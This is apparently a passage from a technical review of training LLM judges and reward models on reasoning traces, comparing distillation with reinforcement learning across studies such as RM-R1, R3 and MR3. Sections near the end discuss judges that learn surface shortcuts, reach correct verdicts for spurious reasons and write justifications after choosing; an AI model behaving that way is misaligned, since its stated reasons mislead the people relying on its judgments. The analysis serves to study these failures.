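At 32B, the two students' averages are nearly equal, but their strengths differ. DeepSeek's student scored 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics items and 74.1% on code, compared with 80.2% and 66.8% for the student trained on judging traces. The student trained on judging traces scored 3.2 points higher on RMB. A judge seems to learn to check calculations from traces that contain them, and to weigh helpfulness and harm from traces that do so. This is only a plausible reading, because the starting models and prompts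 also differ.

The result means that a model that already reasons well may not need its own set of judging traces, at least for mathematics and code. For a model that doesn't reason well, 8,700 traces can substitute for 800,000. The exception is the 7B size, where DeepSeek's student was 11.3 points behind on RMB.

### Students that already reason

Anugraha, Tang and colleagues trained R3 entirely with the negative log-likelihood loss. They used DeepSeek-R1 to write traces for 20,000 examples from 45 public datasets, and kept the roughly 14,000 whose verdict was correct. Given grading criteria in the prompt, R3 can compare two responses, grade one from 1 to 5, or decide whether an answer is true or false.

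Their ablation appears to show a much larger effect than RM-R1's. They trained Qwen3-14B with and without the traces, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters instead of the whole model. The last column gives results on true-or-false questions built from BIG-Bench Hard.

| Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | RewardBench | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81.5% | 88.7% | 91.8% |
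| Trained without traces | 71.2% | 82.6% | 79.8% |
| Trained with traces | 83.5% | 90.2% | 91.9% |

On RM-Bench, the model fine-tuned with traces scores 12.3 points higher than the one fine-tuned on answers only. Most of that gap is a loss from answer-only fine-tuning, which lowered the original Qwen3 model's score by 10.3 points, while fine-tuning with traces raised it by only 2.0. Qwen3 models are reasoning models that already write long traces before any further training. On BIG-Bench Hard, almost the entire difference also comes from answer-only fine-tuning lowering the score. The ablation is good evidence that answer-only fine-tuning harms a reasoning model, but much weaker evidence that training on new traces helps one.

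Leaving out other parts of the training text mattered less. Removing the short explanation that accompanies the score lowered the RM-Bench result by 0.4 points and didn't change the RewardBench result. Removing the grading criteria lowered the RM-Bench result by 7.2 points, and choosing the examples at random instead of for variety lowered it by 6.5. The last two drops are larger than the gain over the untrained model, so the choice of data and prompt may matter at least as much as the decision to distil.

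R3's gains over its starting models also depend on how the researchers measured those models. In the later MR3 project, which extended the method to 72 languages, Anugraha and colleagues retested the same Qwen3 models and got much higher scores for the two smaller ones. All figures in the table are for RewardBench.

| Qwen3 size | Untrained, R3 paper | Untrained, MR3 paper | After R3 training | After MR3 training |
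|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 81.8% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 89.7% |
| 8B | 82.7% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| 14B | 88.7% | 89.7% | 91.0% | 90.8% |

The last three columns come from the MR3 paper, and the 14B version of R3 in them was trained with LoRA on the 4,000 hardest examples. At 4B, R3 training raises the score by 5.7 points over the first baseline but gives no gain over the second. The baselines probably differ because the prompt or settings changed between the two papers, and that change affected the score more than training did.

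MR3's own gains are small but more reliable. Its student models trained on 100,000 traces from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. They improved by 1.1 to 1.7 points on RewardBench, with standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.5 across five evaluations of each trained model. Those deviations don't include variation between training runs.

Training on traces helps a student model far more if it doesn't already reason. MR3 training raised Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 80.6% to 88.2% on RewardBench and from 77.2% to 85.4% on a 23-language version of the test. But the same model fell from 70.0% to 68.1% on IndoPref, a test of Indonesian preferences.

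The best MR3 model, with 14 billion parameters, also slightly outperformed its much larger teacher, averaging 85.0% over four preference benchmarks against the teacher's 84.1%. The student could beat the teacher it imitated because the researchers had kept only examples that the teacher judged correctly under three different language settings. The judgments it learned from were therefore more accurate than the teacher's judgments on the benchmarks.

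### Verifiers that answer yes or no

Zhang and colleagues made the earliest comparison of this kind, between their direct verifier, which answers Yes or No at once, and one that writes a rationale first. They trained both on either school arithmetic or two word puzzles, had them choose among solutions written by another model, and counted how many problems this solved.

The direct verifier, which uses a Yes token instead of a number, did about as well as a scalar one or slightly better, as one would expect from how similar the two losses are. Adding rationales improved substantially on the direct version. On the word puzzles, a program wrote the training rationales, so they contained no errors, and the resulting verifier nearly matched one that is always correct.

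The headline result, a rise from 73% to 93.4% in the share of arithmetic problems solved, compares a single attempt by the solution writer with the rationale-writing verifier's pick from several solutions. Most of that gain could come from having several solutions to choose from. A fairer measure compares the verifier with rationales to the scalar one on the same solutions. On four sets of mathematics questions from MMLU, the verifier with rationales was ahead by 0.5 points in elementary mathematics, 1.3 in high-school mathematics, 3.1 in college mathematics and 3.5 in abstract algebra. All but the elementary set are well beyond the school arithmetic it was trained on.

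Those figures combine the effects of rationales and averaging, because the verifier with rationales normally averages 32 of them for each solution while the scalar model gives one score. In college mathematics, a single rationale was enough to beat the scalar model, so averaging doesn't explain the whole advantage. Training on more rationales per solution also helped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that errors in individual rationales partly cancel out when the student sees several for the same solution. RM-R1 has only one trace per pair, so it would miss this benefit.

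### When reinforcement learning adds little

Chen and colleagues quote results for DeepSeek-GRM-27B, another judge trained in two stages. Reinforcement learning raised its RewardBench score from 84.5% to 86.0% and its RMB score from 67.0% to 69.0%. About three quarters of the RewardBench gain came from the reasoning category, which rose from 79.2% to 83.8%. Hard chat and safety rose by about a point each, and ordinary chat fell by 0.6 points. On RMB, the improvement came from items where the judge picks the best of several responses, while scores for choosing between two barely changed.

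MR3 tested reinforcement learning with an automatic check but left it out because it was less effective in its setting than the negative log-likelihood loss. R3 also left it out, because of cost and performance. R3 compared training on traces with all 14,000 examples against using half for traces and half for reinforcement learning.

These decisions don't necessarily contradict RM-R1. In R3's comparison, reinforcement learning used examples that could have gone to distillation. In RM-R1, it used 64,000 pairs that had no traces, so it took nothing from distillation. MR3 had 100,000 traces and mostly began with models that already reasoned, which left less for reinforcement learning to improve. One pair of results suggests that traces and reinforcement learning can partly replace each other. Starting from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, MR3 reached 88.2% on RewardBench with 100,000 traces and no reinforcement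 learning, and RM-R1 reached 88.2% with 8,700 traces and reinforcement learning. The datasets and teachers were different, so the exact tie is a coincidence, but neither method looks clearly better on this test.

### Size, length and cost

Chen and colleagues found that larger models gained more from RM-R1's training, relative to where they started. They fitted a straight line to the gains at 7B, 14B and 32B and extended it to 72B, a long extrapolation from three points. In MR3, larger models gained less. On the 23-language test, training added 3.1 points at 4B, 1.9 at 8B and 0.7 at 14B. MR3's larger students began closer to their teacher's accuracy, so they had less to learn from it, while RM-R1's students began further behind. Whether larger models gain more or less probably depends more on the accuracy gap between student and teacher than on size itself.

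Average accuracy also rose with the length allowed for each judgment when Chen and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 14B student five times, with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens. They used the same limit in training and testing, so the experiment shows that a higher limit helps a model that has trained with it, but not that an existing judge would improve if allowed to write more.

A reasoning judge takes more time and computation to run than a scalar model because it writes out its reasoning. Chen and colleagues point out that when a judge is used to train another model, it can score one batch of answers while the other model writes the next. Each round then takes as long as the slower task, rather than both combined, though the total computation stays the same.

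Whether training on traces is worthwhile depends on which benchmark one trusts. The best scalar model in Chen and colleagues' tables, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, beat the 32B RM-R1 trained from Qwen-2.5-Instruct by 3.7 points on RewardBench, but lost to it by 8.2 on RM-Bench and 2.5 on RMB. On RM-Bench's hardest level, the scalar model scored 44.8%, which is worse than guessing, while RM-R1 scored 70.4%. On the easiest level, the scalar model scored 91.8% and RM-R1 scored 86.3%. The two models differ in size, starting model and training data, so the comparison doesn't show that the traces caused the difference. It does show that a model can score high on RewardBench and still judge harder pairs poorly.

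### Using the judge to train another model

Reward models are used to improve other models, and accuracy on fixed pairs is a proxy for how well they do that. Anugraha, Tang and colleagues tested several judges by using each one's preferences to train the same model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. GPT-4.1 mini then graded the results on MT-Bench and WildBench, two tests of general helpfulness. The last column gives each judge's own accuracy.

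| Judge | MT-Bench | WildBench | Judge's RM-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.75 | 15.70 | |
| RM-R1, 14B, from DeepSeek's student | 5.98 | 20.42 | 81.5% |
| RM-R1, 32B, from DeepSeek's student | 6.01 | 22.28 | 83.9% |
| R3, 4B | 5.95 | 22.00 | 80.6% |
| R3, 8B | 6.13 | 21.67 | 81.4% |
| R3, 14B, LoRA | 6.20 | 23.45 | 84.2% |
| Nemotron, 49B | 6.38 | 22.83 | |

Every judge improved the model. Among the five judges with RM-Bench scores, the most accurate produced the best result on both tests, but the other results did not follow the order of accuracy. The 4B version of R3, the least accurate of the five, led to a better WildBench score than the 8B version or the 14B RM-R1.

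The differences between the judges are also hard to trust. The WildBench scores span 3.0 points and have no error bars. The starting model scores 15.70 in one table and 12.66 in another table of the same paper, an equally large difference that involves no training.

In that second experiment, R3's grades of single responses were used to train Llama with reinforcement learning. The results were generally weaker and less stable than with DPO. The researchers attribute this to poorly calibrated grades. DPO uses only which response is better, while reinforcement learning also depends on how much better it is. A judge like RM-R1, which picks the better of two responses, avoids the problem but can't grade a single response.

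Anugraha and colleagues repeated the DPO test for MR3 with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. On an instruction-following test, the model's win rate against GPT-4.1 mini rose from 49.1% to 57.3% in English and from 39.1% to 45.2% across 23 languages. Using a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron judge instead of MR3 gave about the same win rate in English and a higher one, 47.0%, across all the languages. Training with MR3 gave better results on general knowledge and mathematics. For example, the model solved 65.9% of a multilingual version of AIME 2024 when trained with MR3 as the judge and 63.4% when trained with Nemotron.

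These experiments show that judges trained on traces can improve another model, sometimes as much as judges three times their size. The experiments don't show how much of that improvement comes from the traces, because none of them tests the same judge before distillation or after answer-only fine-tuning. Before distillation, Qwen3-14B scores only about a point below MR3 on RewardBench, so it might have produced nearly the same improvement.

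## Does the reward model learn sound reasons or surface patterns?

A judge can choose the right response for a bad reason. If better answers also tend to be longer, a judge that only compares lengths will often be right, and its accuracy on similar pairs won't reveal the shortcut. A chat model trained with that judge then learns to write longer answers instead of better ones. Chen and colleagues give this kind of overfitting as the reason RM-R1 switches to reinforcement learning in its second stage. They write that distilled models often overfit to patterns in their training data, and they support the switch with a formal argument in an appendix.

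### RM-R1's argument about shortcuts

The argument compares two rules for choosing a verdict. The true criterion is always right. The shortcut, such as "choose the longer response", usually agrees with it but not always. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the distillation data on which the two rules disagree, and $\delta$ the share in the environment, meaning all the inputs the judge might meet. The argument has five steps:

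1. Developers keep only high-reward examples for distillation and discard the rest.
2. The two rules disagree more often among the discarded examples than among the kept ones, because following the shortcut tends to lower the reward when they disagree.
3. It follows that $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\delta$.
4. A judge that follows the shortcut is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of the distillation data and a share $\delta$ of the environment. A judge that follows the true criterion is never wrong.
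5. Giving up the shortcut therefore improves the imitation loss by $\varepsilon$ and the expected reward by the larger amount $\delta$.

The third step is a short calculation. If a share $\alpha$ of the examples passes the filter and the rules disagree on a share $d$ of the rest, then $\delta = \alpha\varepsilon + (1-\alpha)d$, which gives

$$\delta - \varepsilon = (1-\alpha)(d - \varepsilon)$$

Suppose that 75% of examples pass the filter, and the shortcut fails on 2% of those and 30% of the others. Then $\delta$ is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 30%, or 9%. Dropping the shortcut improves the imitation loss by 2 percentage points and the reward by 9. Chen and colleagues argue that training noise can obscure the smaller improvement, so the student keeps the shortcut, while reinforcement learning provides a much stronger training signal to drop it.

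They add that a small dataset may contain no pairs where the shortcut fails. If it fails on one pair in 10,000, a set of 8,700 pairs has a 42% chance of containing no such pair, while a set of 64,000 has a 99.8% chance of containing at least one.

### How much of the argument applies to RM-R1

The proof is correct, but its assumptions don't match RM-R1 well. Whenever $\varepsilon$ is above zero, the judge that follows the true criterion is the best one under both objectives. The argument is therefore only about the strength of the signal, and it doesn't show that 2 points would be too weak. In a set of 8,700 pairs, 2% is 174 pairs, and once a student has learned everything else, all its remaining loss comes from those pairs.

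The reward signal can also be weaker than expected from $\delta$, because $\delta$ compares two finished judges, not the steps between them. On a pair where the shortcut fails, a student that follows the shortcut in 95% of its judgments has a 70% chance of getting all seven judgments wrong, in which case it learns nothing from that pair.

The proof also uses a different loss. Its imitation objective counts wrong verdicts, whereas RM-R1's distillation minimises the negative log-likelihood of the trace and the verdict together. The difference matters most on pairs where the two rules choose the same response, because both rules then have the same verdict error but can have different token losses. The teacher's trace multiplies 17 by 6, and a student that was about to write "Response A is longer" gives that multiplication a low probability. Writing the shortcut therefore raises the token loss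 on nearly every pair. The student might still learn to write the teacher's reasons while choosing by length, but the proof fits answer-only fine-tuning much better than distillation with traces.

RM-R1 also seems to lack the filter in the first step, since o3 rewrote the failed traces rather than discarding them. If the 8,700 distillation pairs were a representative sample, the rules would disagree equally often in both stages, which in the example means 9%, or about 780 of those pairs. The argument applies more directly to rejection sampling, which discards failed traces.

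Chen and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning explores the environment. In a driving task, a learner that turns the wrong way reaches roads that the demonstrations never covered. A judge's verdict, however, doesn't affect which pair it sees next, and both of RM-R1's stages take their prompts and responses from a fixed dataset. The student does explore by writing its own traces, which exposes it to its own mistakes, but the proof describes a judge as a rule from inputs to verdicts and leaves traces out. The second stage covers more exceptions mainly because it has 64,000 pairs, and any other method trained on those pairs would see the same exceptions.

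One of the appendix's remarks changes the setting further by treating the shortcut as the teacher's own behaviour and having the teacher supply the labels. The shortcut then has zero imitation loss and the true criterion has a loss of $\varepsilon$, so imitation would favour the shortcut. That would be a stronger objection to imitation, but it contradicts the proposition's assumption that the labels are correct. It also doesn't describe RM-R1, where the verdicts come from the preference data.

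Sometimes the preference data contains the shortcut. Chen and colleagues removed part of the Skywork collection in which a formatting marker appeared only in rejected responses. The preferred responses in that part were also usually a single turn of conversation, while the rejected ones ran over several. A model that looked for the marker would have judged all of those pairs correctly, so reinforcement learning would have rewarded the shortcut as fully as imitation would have. The researchers also trained on 8,504 pairs that they list under "length bias", presumably to make length a less reliable guide.

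The argument supports a narrower claim than intended. It shows that discarding hard cases can make a shortcut look better than it is, and that a reward for the verdict penalises the student when a shortcut makes its own judgment wrong. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning removes shortcuts better than imitation does on the same pairs.

### Does imitation memorise?

Chen and colleagues' broader claim rests on *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) whose title is its conclusion.

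The survey by Yu and colleagues lists overfitting among the weaknesses of the standard method, but it also collects results that don't fit the slogan. Several groups found that models fine-tuned without traces generalised poorly or got much worse at reasoning. Others found that longer traces improved results on unfamiliar kinds of problem, although in one 2026 study accuracy fell again when traces became too long. In that study, the best length increased with the difficulty of the task and decreased as the model became more capable. All the models in these comparisons learned by imitation, so the text they imitate must affect how much they memorise.

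Variety in the data matters too. According to the survey, Lin and colleagues (2025) systematically reworded the prompts so that the model would not tie its behaviour to particular phrases. The weighting of tokens also matters, as Dynamic Fine-Tuning showed without changing the demonstrations.

The claim that imitation leads to memorisation is therefore too broad. Memorisation is a risk when the standard loss is used on narrow data, and most of the evidence comes from models that solve problems, not models that judge answers. For judge models, studies that examine the written reasons also provide direct evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen surface patterns.

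### Comparing the judge's reasons with people's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of the reasons given by human experts a judge also finds. They used HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences that includes the annotators' explanations. For 1,000 pairs of responses, split equally between general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks, GPT-5 turned the explanations into a list of separate points for each pair and removed vague or repeated ones. This left three to seven points per pair, averaging 4.4. The researchers checked 93 of these lists by hand.

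The judge then has to list its five most important reasons before giving a verdict. Another model compares the two lists and gives each human point a score from 0 to 1, depending on how fully one of the judge's reasons covers it. No reason can count for two points, so a single broad complaint can't match everything. The result, called rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the judge recovers:

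$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of human points for pair $k$, and $S_k$ is the total score under the best possible matching.

One example compares two responses to a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and a mention of playing in advance. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose response B, as the experts had. The experts noted that response A left out the product's name, used hashtags, and exceeded the limit, and that response B didn't mention playing in advance. o3 found three of these four points, and o3-mini found none. o3-mini praised response B for its emoji and for having "Under 100 Characters" in its heading, but didn't count the characters.

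Across 19 models, accuracy and consistency generally rose together, but o3-mini was nearly as accurate as o3 while its consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash fell behind Gemini 3 Pro in a similar way. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human points. The measure seems stable. Two different matching models gave nearly identical scores ($R^2$ = 0.98), and the ranking of judges was similar on 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

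Wang and colleagues call the gap "deceptive alignment", but their measure doesn't show that a model is pretending to share its developers' goals, which is what the term usually means. It doesn't directly measure soundness either, since a judge can find a valid reason that the annotators missed. The instructions for breaking up the explanations also kept only criticisms, so a judge gets no credit for correctly describing the strengths of the better response.

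Their training experiment is more relevant to RM-R1. They trained Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning, once with a reward for the verdict alone and once with that reward multiplied by a score for the reasons. The score also depends on the order of the reasons. If two of five reasons match two of four human points, the score is 0.50 when the matching reasons come first and 0.16 when they come last.

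| Training | Human points recovered, HelpSteer3 | Human points recovered, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the verdict | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The reward for verdicts rose almost identically in both runs, so the judge could learn to choose correctly without continuing to give good reasons. Under the verdict reward alone, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge often chooses first and then praises its choice. With the combined reward, the share fell to 0.05%, partly because the judge was also rewarded for matching lists that contain only criticisms. Those lists can't explain the rise under the verdict reward alone, which didn't use them.

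The combined reward also produced a more accurate judge. Averaged over two benchmarks, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 82.9% when trained with the combined reward and 76.8% when trained with the verdict reward. The researchers then used the larger judges to train another model, which scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of a general test with the combined-reward judge and 62.0% with the verdict-reward judge.

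### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, apply a stricter test by checking whether a judge that reaches the right verdict also identifies the main reason for it. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and one response is sympathetic while the other is clinical. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but for its bullet points. They call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts for which the judge fails to identify the main reason.

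Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation for each pair. For HelpSteer3 it combines the annotators' comments, and for two other datasets it justifies the given label. Gemini then identifies the decisive factors in the reference and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the judge's trace names them. A judge's fidelity is the share of all pairs on which the verdict is correct and the reasons pass this check. The table gives results on HelpSteer3.

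| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious share of correct verdicts | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B, another reasoning judge | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| RM-R1, 32B, from DeepSeek's student | 73.2% | 50.7% | 36.1% |
| RM-R1, 32B, with judging traces | 75.1% | 32.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, reward for the verdict | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, reward for verdict and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

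These judges differ by about three points in accuracy but by thirty points in spurious share. The closest available comparison for isolating the effect of distillation is between the two versions of RM-R1. Both were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for the verdict, but only one was first trained on the 8,700 judging traces. That version had a lower spurious share on all three datasets: 32.9% against 50.7% on this one, 18.3% against 25.0% on RewardBench 2, and 30.0% against 46.5% on PPE-Preference.

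This favours the judging traces, although the two versions also differ in their starting models and prompts. The distilled version's prompt requires a list of weighted criteria and a point-by-point evaluation, which might make that version more likely to mention the decisive factor even if distillation did not improve its reasoning. There is also no score for either version before reinforcement learning, which could itself have raised or lowered the spurious share.

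The verdict reward clearly raised the share for Qwen3-14B, by 6.9 points on HelpSteer3 and nearly 9 on each of the other two datasets. The changes were much smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model, and its share fell slightly on HelpSteer3. These experiments therefore give little support to the idea that reinforcement learning on verdicts reliably replaces shortcuts with sound criteria, although it doesn't always make the reasons worse.

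The reference explanations are a weak point. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them, but when it acted as a judge on PPE-Preference, it agreed with only 62.7% of the labels. For many of the other pairs, it presumably had to write a "golden" justification for a choice it would not have made. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini as a judge, it had by far the lowest spurious share, 5.6% on HelpSteer3, but it was also the grader and used its own references. Lai and colleagues accept that a pair may have several valid explanations, but argue that this matters little in practice because other strong models also score well, such as GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, which had a spurious share of 11.7%.

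That low figure can be consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that the best models recover only 40% of the human points on pairs from the same collection, because the two studies measure different things. A judge that names the decisive flaw but misses three minor ones passes Lai and colleagues' check, even though it recovers only 25% of the human points.

### Do better reasons make a better trainer?

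A chat model can learn much better from one judge than from another with similar accuracy, so the reasons behind a judge's verdicts may matter too. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with different judges and averaged its results on eight tests of mathematics, science, code, instruction following and conversation. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate as judges. The reward rose steadily with both, but the trained model's average collapsed with RRM-32B and improved with Qwen3-14B.

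They then correlated each judge's accuracy and fidelity with the average score of the model it had trained. Across the three datasets, the correlations were 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy and 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity. The size of this gap depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. Recalculating from the published averages of the other six judges gives 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity is still the better predictor, but by a much smaller margin, and all six judges come from the same model family.

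The direct comparisons depend less on that one case. Models trained with the 14B judge averaged 61.7 when the judge had been rewarded for both verdicts and reasons, and 59.4 when it had been rewarded for verdicts alone. With the 8B judge, the averages were 59.7 and 57.6. Rewarding the 8B judge for verdicts alone raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the 57.6 average was no better than the 58.1 obtained with the untrained 8B judge.

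### Why a verdict reward leaves the reasons free

As Sun and colleagues point out, rewarding only the verdict gives the same average reward to judges that reach the label equally often, whatever their reasoning. The distribution of traces for a given verdict, $p_\theta(r \mid x, l)$, can therefore shift towards whatever is easiest to write. The mismatch term in the distillation loss is the part that prevents this.

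The authors' own method, DECERT, grades the reasons without a reference explanation. They object that a trace can differ from a reference and still be valid, or resemble it while making unsupported claims. DECERT instead breaks each trace into claims and calculates three scores:

- Soundness measures whether the cited evidence supports each claim and whether each conclusion follows from the claims before it.
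- Coverage measures how many important differences between the responses the trace addresses. Another model lists those differences without seeing the trace.
- Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to settle the verdict, even if every criterion the trace left open went the other way.

Decision support is scored from 0 to 1. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%, and the trace proves only that response B is entirely better on accuracy. In the worst case, response A is entirely better on everything else, so B's lead is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which converts to a score of 0.4. If the trace also proves that B is entirely better on comprehensiveness, the lead is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the score is 0.7.

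The overall grade is the geometric mean of the three scores, so one serious weakness lowers it more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.55 instead of 0.67. For each pair, the researchers sampled eight judgments, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, and ranked any correct verdict above any wrong one. When all eight were correct, they trained the judge to prefer the best-reasoned judgment to the worst-reasoned if the gap was large enough. These cases made up about 3,000 of the 8,000 preference pairs. A reward based only on the verdict would have provided no training signal for them, because both judgments in each pair were correct.

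With the same source data, Qwen3-8B scored 76.2% on RM-Bench when trained this way and 73.5% when only the verdicts determined the training examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 67.0% and 63.3%. The gains are moderate and depend on the models that extract and check the claims. Still, in all three studies, which used different definitions of a good reason, supervising the reasons produced more accurate judges than supervising only the verdicts.

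That is partly an argument for distillation, which also supervises the trace. But the three methods reward a judge for the content of its reasons, however they are worded, while the negative log-likelihood loss trains it to reproduce the teacher's wording, whether the teacher's reasons are good or bad. The results show that traces need supervision, but they don't show that token-by-token copying is a good way to provide it, because none of the studies compares its method with ordinary distillation on the same pairs.

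### The two sickle-cell judgments

Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of distillation with two judges built from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both were trained with reinforcement learning, but only one was trained on judging traces first. In the example, the judges compare two responses to a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A is a bare list of eleven items. Response B explains the disease, describes seven symptoms and recommends seeing a healthcare provider.

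The judge without distillation weighted relevance at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, and clarity and organisation at 30%, with no criterion for accuracy. It copied out both lists and chose response A, citing A's wide range of symptoms and describing response B as less organised. The distilled judge gave accuracy the highest weight. It flagged "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss" as not typical of the disease and chose B, which Chen and colleagues treat as the correct verdict.

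The contrast is consistent with the judge having learned from the traces to check whether a medical answer is true. But its medical check is less reliable than it looks. Vision loss is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease, which can damage the retina. The judge also accepted response B's claim about dark pigmentation on the hands and feet, which is not a typical symptom. It had learned to put accuracy first, but lacked the medical knowledge to assess it reliably.

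A single example chosen by the researchers can show that such a difference occurs, but not how often. Both judges sample their text, so either might have picked different criteria on another attempt. Chen and colleagues attribute the better criteria to knowledge acquired during distillation. Testing that would require counting how often the two judges include accuracy among their criteria, and how often their factual objections are right, over many medical questions with several attempts at each.

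### Did the stated reason cause the verdict?

A reason is sound if it is true and supports the verdict. It caused the verdict if the judge would have chosen differently without it. A reason can meet either condition without meeting the other. When o3-mini praised the emoji in response B, it may have been accurately reporting a poor reason for its verdict. The distilled judge might have preferred response B for its length and then written sound reasons about accuracy that had no effect on its choice.

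In a model that writes its trace before its verdict, the content of the responses has to determine the trace, and the trace has to determine the verdict. A researcher could test the second link by keeping the responses fixed, replacing the trace with one that argues for the other side, and checking whether the verdict changes. Even if it does, the model may already have favoured one response before writing the trace and then written the trace to justify it, as a model trained on label-conditioned traces might. To test the first link, the researcher could change a response. If they deleted vision loss and skin lesions from response A's list and the model still raised the same objection about accuracy, or still preferred B just as strongly, that objection probably didn't determine the verdict.

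Chen and colleagues say that RM-R1 faithfully follows its own criteria, but their evidence is the text of the judgments, not an experiment of this kind. The spurious correctness and consistency scores are also based only on what the judge wrote. DECERT's decision-support score comes closer because it measures whether the verdict follows from the reasons, but a skilful justification written after the choice would pass easily.

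In one failed experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for its reasons alone, and it began to give verdicts that contradicted them. The judge had learned to write the reasons annotators would have written, but the reward did not require it to base its verdicts on them. Distillation reduces this risk by also training on the verdict, although the verdict contributes only a tiny share of the loss.

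Swapping the order of the two responses is the closest thing to a causal test of a reward model's reasons. The swap doesn't change their content, so if the judge then prefers the other response, its stated reasons about content can't fully explain the verdict. Sun and colleagues count how often a judge is right in both orders. Training with DECERT raised this rate by up to 14.8 points over the untrained judges, without using swapped pairs. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, Qwen3-8B was right in both orders on 52.0% of pairs with DECERT and 48.3% with verdict-only training. These figures don't give the rate of reversals, because the remaining pairs include some that the judge got wrong both times. A judge that is right in both orders could also still rely on length or formatting, because swapping the responses doesn't change them.
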